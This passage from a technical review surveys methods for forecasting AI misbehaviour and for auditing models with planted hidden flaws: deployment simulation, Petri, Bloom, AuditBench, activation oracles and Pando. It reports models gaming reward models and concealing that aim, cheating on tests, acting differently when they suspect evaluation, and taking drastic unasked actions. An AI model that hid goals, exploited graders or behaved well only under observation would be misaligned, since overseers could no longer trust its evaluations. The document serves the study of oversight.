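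The researchers had committed in advance to a formal comparison with those old rates. If a forecast is *p*, and *K* of *N* real replies turn out to have the fault, its score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

A lower score means the forecast made the real count less surprising. Deployment simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

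OpenAI reasonably argues that the large changes matter most. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, and selecting the cases where the old rate proved badly wrong is bound to make it look like a poor forecast.

The team didn't make all of its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The first set had no clear advantage over the old rates (*p* = 0.64) or over estimates from the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.13).

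### An unrealistic environment and changed conversations

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any gap must come from the artificial environment. Comparing this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the change in conversations. The two errors multiply:

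$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{conversations}}$$

If the environment cut a fault's rate to one fifth and the old conversations doubled it, the forecast would be two fifths of the true rate.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software that serves users. They say they have since fixed this. Changes in conversations could matter more when a new model offers new abilities. Even under a single model, fault rates often varied more over time than between releases, so using the most recent conversations may improve forecasts.

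Tools are harder to imitate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. A third model compared real and simulated versions of the same session and judged which was real. At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the tool simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. Sessions that look real should give better forecasts, but the researchers did not compare their forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, with its later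 behaviour.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For those, a developer still needs importance sampling or another method for rare events.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has the private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 shared with the users' consent. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the fault rates with those in OpenAI's private data.

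The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 for forecasts based on WildChat and 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0 in the categories that depend most on that reasoning.

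In six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work, forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, since the average error was small for three of the models. Still, it is unsurprising that the forecasts were worse in these categories, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

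### Petri, Bloom and what their scores mean

Outsiders can also have a model invent the conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool for this. A researcher gives an auditor model a short seed instruction, for example to act as a hospital administrator whose files reveal a monitoring system that the tested model could switch off. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls, adapting to what the tested model does. A judge model then scores the transcript on dozens of qualities, such as deception of the user.

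A Petri score is an average over the seeds, so it depends on which seeds the researcher chose. Suppose 20 of 181 seeds give a model a chance to deceive, and it deceives every time. Its average score for deception is 11%. Adding 20 more such seeds would raise the score to 20% without any change in the model. Anthropic therefore says that the scores are useful for comparing models but rarely mean much in absolute terms. The auditor also affects the score, and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the behavior an auditor elicits can depend on the background information it receives.

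*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for measuring one behaviour in depth. A model analyses a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, acts them out with the tested model, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. A rate of 30% means the behaviour was strong in 30% of scenarios designed to produce it, so ordinary users might see it far less often. Bloom distinguished models instructed to behave oddly from ordinary ones for nine out of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

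Rankings can also depend on Bloom's settings. When Gupta and colleagues changed how much reasoning the evaluating model did, the ranking of four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves shifted considerably, although Sonnet 4.5 was always the least biased.

Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then compared the results with published Petri scores. For the 11 models that had both, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising because WildChat contains everyday requests, while Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday faults may reflect a general tendency that also shows up when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday faults, such as making things up.

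The second explanation seems more likely. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) found that newer models did better than older ones on most of its measures, so two tests could produce similar rankings just because models are improving in general. Sheahan and Carroll also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the WildChat ranking with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

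### Simulated customers at a bank

Invented conversations are more useful for forecasting if they resemble real ones. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tried to make them realistic at Nubank, a digital bank, using a simulator from Guardrails AI. One model plays a customer, such as someone with a missing card, and replies to the bank's agent. The agent's tools return made-up responses, so it doesn't touch real accounts. Unlike deployment simulation, this method covers whole conversations.

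Researchers simulated 250 conversations with each of four versions of an agent that had already served customers, and compared the failure scores with those from 1,000 real conversations per version. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The scores had a correlation of 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions. Ranking the four versions at random would do at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator did much worse, ranking the best version last.

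The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote no more than 50 words in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Experts who read a mixture of both correctly identified 84% of the real conversations and 70% of the simulated ones.

Nubank then used the simulator to screen 29 configurations of a newer agent, in over 16,000 simulated conversations, and chose one to try on customers. After further work on its prompt, the chosen configuration raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.8 percentage points in a live trial, with no clear change in satisfaction. The trial can't show how well the simulator separates good configurations from bad ones, because the rejected ones never reached customers.

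### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Suppose a model has failure rate *r_a* when it thinks it is in a test and *r_u* when it doesn't, and that it thinks so in a share *a* of test conversations and a share *b* of real ones. If nothing else differs, the test is wrong by

$$\text{test rate}-\text{real rate}=(a-b)(r_a-r_u)$$

With *a* = 70%, *b* = 10%, *r_a* = 2% and *r_u* = 6%, the test gives a failure rate of 3.2%, but the real rate is 5.6%. If the model behaves worse when it suspects a test, the test overestimates the real rate.

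Researchers usually worry that models will behave better in tests than in real use, but the reverse also happens. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

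Models' beliefs about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in their input, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. The test and real situations were only approximately matched, so some of the gap may have other causes.

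Experiments that change only the model's belief about whether it is being tested give cleaner evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small test on one task with a tempting shortcut. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. But being told about a test may affect a model more than its own suspicions do.

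Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's report, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, and results on other tests changed little. Before the change, the model may have been behaving better because it suspected a test. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

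More realistic tests give mixed results too. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the audit more realistic in 10% of pairs, and in 26% when the auditor revised each action using the tested model's criticism. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. The revised scenarios were also subtler and less extreme, so the change in scores doesn't isolate the effect of awareness of being tested. The new scenarios no longer provoked GPT-5.5's worst behaviour, which had been drastic action such as emailing a regulator unasked.

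Researchers also lack a good way to measure a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether a conversation is a test doesn't reveal whether it had noticed while answering, and that a model may notice without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found at least three traits that were only weakly related, so a single rate can be misleading. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a safety review in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

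Deployment simulation avoids many of the clues that usually show a model it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. However, GPT-5.2 had written all the replies in the simulated conversations itself. For a new model, another model would have written the earlier replies, and this comparison doesn't show whether the new model could recognise the simulation from them.

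### Errors by the grader

All these methods use one model to grade another. If the grader catches a share *s* of faulty replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of good ones, a true rate *r* appears as

$$r_{\text{measured}}=s\,r+f\,(1-r)$$

If a grader catches 80% of failures (*s*) and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 acceptable responses (*f*), a true failure rate of 10 per 100,000 is measured as 18. If the true rate doubles to 20, the measured rate rises only to 26. Deployment simulation uses the same grader before and after release, so its forecast can match the measured rate exactly even when both are far from the true rate.

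Checks against human labels are encouraging but small. Gupta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between Claude Opus 4.1's scores and their own on 40 transcripts. GPT-5 often gave the same transcript different scores when asked again. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 65 transcripts and got better agreement when the judge scored one quality at a time instead of all at once. Judges can detect some behaviors, such as a model stating something it has privately judged to be false, only by reading the model's reasoning. These behaviors would become harder to detect if future models reasoned less openly.

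OpenAI made the models in the main study, wrote the grading prompts and holds the conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the study. The researchers disclosed two mistakes they found after seeing the outcomes, and correcting them made their method look worse. An independent reviewer could check the results by hand-labelling a sample of replies from both the simulation and real use, including some that the grader had passed.

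## Which tools find a flaw that was planted on purpose?

Forecasts of misbehaviour cover only the faults that someone listed or an automated search found, and nobody knows how many the search missed. Other tools have the same problem. If an investigator examines the X-ray model's internal features and finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound, or the tool may be bad at finding that kind of fault.

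To test a tool, researchers build a known fault into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the investigators find it with and without the tool. They often call the flawed model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

A fair comparison includes an investigator with no special tools, because many flaws can be found through ordinary conversation with the model, and a tool should be credited only for what it adds. The comparison should also include models without flaws. An investigator who reports every conceivable flaw will find all the planted ones, and only tests on models without flaws show how many of the reports are false alarms.

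### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known early trial, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgements and scores their answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used specially written documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really have these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

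Four teams then investigated the model. They had to explain one of its odd habits and list others with the same cause. The three teams that could also search a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. This fits the view that the data were crucial, but if one team had failed at random, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder, which represents the model's activations using a few features from a large learned set. One feature responded to training documents about reward models' errors, and those documents revealed the planted flaw. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence turned up the documents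 equally well, so finding them did not require access to the model's activations.

The autoencoder did better when the investigators started from a symptom. For example, when the model put chocolate in an omelette, using that recipe to search the data found only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

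Human teams can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic later had a language model play it. This automated investigator tended to stick to an early guess, and it won 13% of the time. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Both success rates may be lower on other models, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the investigator.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

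One flawed model can't show whether a tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in four versions each, making 56 models. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. All the models were trained not to confess to their planted behaviour.

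The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right. With 13 tool sets and 16 runs for each combination, there were 11,648 runs in total.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
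| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer begun by someone else, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of an automated audit with Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

A blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues reports a slightly higher success rate with chat alone, about 37%. In each of the three best tools, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results together. Without the helper, the investigator seldom used the methods well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it.

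The best result also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Half learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on the document-trained models, probably because continuing raw text resembles their training. In the hardest group of 14 models, all trained on conversations, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

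Tools that use the model's activations had mixed results. In the easiest group, the five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but in the hardest they lowered it by 3.8 points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which turns middle-layer activations into words, helped little overall, with some exceptions. For example, one document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about activations) and 15 with each of two generated-prompt tools.

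### Good evidence that investigators failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without an investigator, and found that useful evidence often didn't lead the investigator to the flaw. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. It had to form the right hypothesis from a vague clue, which is harder than checking one that someone else has supplied.

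A tool can also distract an investigator from a flaw it would otherwise have found. Using chat alone, the investigator identified one model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. When given results from Petri, which has a model invent test conversations, it did so in only 37, because it concentrated on Petri's leads. Petri's results did help with a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41. Steering models towards honesty caused a different problem by making them admit to faults they didn't have.

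Some of this may be the investigator's weakness rather than the tools', since a more capable model might test its leads more widely. The success rates also don't measure how often the investigator raised false alarms, because it always made ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones.

### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as part of their input. The investigator writes a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", after a row of placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the program adds one list of the studied model's activations, *vᵢ*, to the oracle's own activations *hᵢ* at each placeholder:

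$$h_i'=h_i+\|h_i\|\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The scaling gives the added activations the same magnitude as the oracle's own, whichever layer they came from. The oracle then answers in ordinary language, which it learned to do from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to use a passage's activations to predict the words before or after it.

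The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets that never appeared in the prompt. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On models following secret instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracles often guessed wrongly, though, and had not been trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with two of the usual training tasks and proposes replacements. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle further on a model's activations can leave it unable to detect particular concepts.

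### Models with known decision rules

A tool may seem to reveal a secret that the right prompt would also have revealed. To control for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, varied how models were trained to explain their decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes-or-no questions about descriptions with ten fields, such as whether to buy a car with the listed features. Each copy followed its own decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies were trained to explain their decisions truthfully, a third were trained to give false explanations based on other fields, and a third were not trained to give explanations.

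The reason for this design can be stated exactly. Let *D* be a set of questions with the model's answers, *V* its own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0\le\text{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

The last term, *I*, is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the answers, the explanation and the new input. If a truthful explanation lets the reader work out every decision, *I* is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. Tools can therefore help most when explanations are missing or false. The formula sets only a loose limit on the gain, since a gain of 5 points requires only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 units of information, less than 1% of the information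 in a coin flip.

In the trial, GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen inputs, the model's answers, and one tool's output for the same inputs, then proposed a rule for the model's decisions. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that were predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten answers | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
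|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for explanations worked best when those explanations were true. When they were missing or false, only the two gradient-based methods helped, by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which links features into a graph of how the model produced an output, gave no reliable gain.

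The gradient-based methods identified the fields that mattered much better than these figures suggest. For models without trained explanations, relevance patching raised a combined score for precision and recall from 61.6% to 78.4%. Much of this advantage disappeared because GPT-5.1 also had to work out the thresholds, such as the horsepower above which a model would buy a car. For four-field rules, every method predicted only 57% to 61% of decisions correctly.

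A simple program was told that the rules were decision trees but saw only the ten answers. By taking a majority vote among trees that fitted those answers, it scored 77.1% without trained explanations and 78.5% with false ones. GPT-5.1 had therefore not made full use of the answers, and the gradients may have helped partly by providing guidance that a better reasoner wouldn't have needed.

### Why gradients helped

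Relevance patching is a fast substitute for activation patching, an experiment in which one replaces a component's activation with its value from a different prompt and sees how the output changes. Running this for every component is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output, but the estimate can be very poor in deep networks. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

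$$\text{estimated effect}=\big(n(x_{\text{other}})-n(x)\big)\cdot\rho$$

Here *n(x)* is the component's activation for the prompt *x*. To calculate ρ, the program passes the output score back through the network under rules that keep the total constant. One rule corrects double counting in gradient times input. At (2, 3), that method gives each factor of *x₁x₂* the whole product, 6, and the rule halves each share to 3. Other rules treat some varying quantities, such as attention weights, as constants. In the most striking case, for one type of component in GPT-2 Large on a single grammatical task, the estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with real activation patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients.

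Zhong and colleagues examined what each tool's scores depended on in 80 of the car-buying models. Whether a field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% in the gradient's, but no more than about 2% for the other tools they analysed. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. The word "colour" is present in the activations of a model that reads a car's colour, whether or not the colour affects the decision. Gradients measure an effect on the output, so they are better suited to finding which fields the rule uses.

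### Stroke models with planted errors

The trial closest to the hospital's situation used models that predict what happens to patients after a stroke. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large international trial and made three flawed copies of each. They planted each flaw by adding an error δ to the model's output:

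$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$$

The output *f* is the log-odds of a bad outcome. In some copies, δ was −1 for one group of patients, such as older patients with a particular symptom, which would cut a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. Other copies had a jump of 1, up or down, at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. In the rest, the researchers reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that being unconscious, for example, might lower the predicted risk.

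GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could submit any inputs and see the predictions, but nothing else. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect, so it found 23 of the 24 flaws. A script the researchers wrote for this task found all 24, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no list, but its instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the trial doesn't show how well it would find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

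The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a predefined test, which usually required an average effect of at least 0.25. Nearly two thirds of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to pass, and others were true only of some patients. But the researchers could not find the reported problem at all in 164 cases, or 15% of all the reports checked.

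On flawed models, the auditor almost always listed the planted error first, which makes a long list less of a problem. But in 21 of 24 runs on sound models, it also reported at least one problem, and the first one listed passed the check in only 6 runs. A hospital that always acted on the top item would often be responding to a problem that didn't exist. It could avoid most of these mistakes by having a program test each reported problem on the model, which doesn't require patient outcomes.

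Liu and Yang also tested whether the auditor could learn something new about strokes from a model. It extracted 601 unexpected relationships from the eight sound models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of variables. An ordinary statistical scan of the training data produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. When the researchers first discarded relationships that weren't clear in the training data, the two methods performed about equally, at 33% and 30%. A model can contain a lot of noise, and an accurate description of the model includes that noise.

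### Why the trials disagree

Sparse autoencoders led one human team to the answer in 90 minutes, but they helped AuditBench's investigator little and were no help in Pando. Much of the difference depends on what the investigators had to find. In the 2025 game, the odd behaviour was caused by a subject, the errors of reward models, which is something a feature can represent. In Pando, all ten fields were visible and the investigators had to find which ones mattered. Gradients show this, but only for a given output, so it's hard to see how an investigator in AuditBench could have used them before noticing something odd.

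The number of queries also matters. For models with missing or false explanations, relevance patching's lead over the answers alone grew to about 10 points when Pando's investigator saw three answers instead of ten, and it shrank with more answers. The clinical auditor could query a model thousands of times in a single step, which leaves little for an internal tool to add. When Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two sound networks, its descriptions of those networks hardly improved.

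Investigators differ in how well they use a tool's output. In Pando, GPT-5.1 always received that output, so it could not fail by neglecting the tool, as Haiku did in AuditBench, but it might still have misread the output. Zhong and colleagues tested for this by measuring how well the raw scores separated fields in the rule from other fields. The gradient-based scores had an AUROC above 0.79. The autoencoder's scores were at chance, about 0.50, so in that trial its output didn't show which fields were in the rule.

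### How the flaw was planted

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in models, using different training methods for the same quirk, and measured how easily tools found them. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The seven methods included training on example conversations, on documents about the quirk, and on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find.

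The tools' success still varied widely among the 61 resulting models, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference. The researchers also trained 96 more models on the answers of a flawed one, a process called distillation. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in a model, which distilled models don't inherit. Most successes also relied on comparing the flawed model with the original, which an outside auditor may not have.

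Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that Pando's models had become worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 of the models with pairs of better and worse answers, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens's results improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* study, the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge test. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

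This seems to conflict with the *Lottery* study, in which the more realistic models were harder to read, but "realistic" has a different meaning in each study. Szablewski and colleagues wanted the model to acquire the flaw as it would in normal training, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted the rest of the model to stay intact, and a model could meet either condition without the other.

To keep a model intact, Wang and colleagues recommend mixing the flawed model's weights with the original's:

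$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{flawed}}$$

In one model trained to choose more aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias appeared about as often at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, while the other measures moved back towards the original model's values.

A language model then audited 163 models with biases about patients' sex, age or race. The Jacobian lens, a corrected version of the logit lens, revealed more in models with the race bias when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less in models with the sex bias when they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, and the models differed in other ways.

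### Flaws that arise naturally

It is uncertain whether the results above apply to flaws that nobody planted, such as the X-ray model's reliance on the ward's marker, and the best direct test is discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that language models showed without any special training and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator changed the names "max" and "min" in the program to "a" and "b", the model misread it in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model.

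The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in words all failed to improve its predictions. The tools usually showed both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom a link between them. The last tool's descriptions included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The researchers excluded steering and other interventions because these could come close to running the experiment itself. They also didn't test gradient methods, the ones that had worked in Pando.

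The study also covered only behaviour that was already visible. Someone who has noticed an odd answer can edit the prompt and run it again, and a full investigation in this study cost one or two dollars. An internal tool would be more useful for faults that no one has noticed or that a model conceals, and the auditing games are still the main evidence about such faults.

Zhong and colleagues argue that planted flaws are easy cases, so a tool that misses them is unlikely to find harder ones. This is reasonable when the model is otherwise intact, but Wang and colleagues show that a damaged model can make a tool look worse than it is. Successes are riskier to generalise, because the tool may have detected traces left by the artificial training rather than the flaw itself.

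Some methods have found both planted and natural flaws. An automated auditor that Anthropic built for Claude 4 found seven of ten planted behaviours, and it also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted. But nobody knows how many natural flaws it missed, which makes it hard to judge how much a clean audit should reassure us. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a serious natural flaw, and an auditor that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the auditor catches 70% of natural flaws, the same rate as for planted ones, the chance falls to 7%. If it catches only 20% of natural flaws, the chance falls only to 17%.
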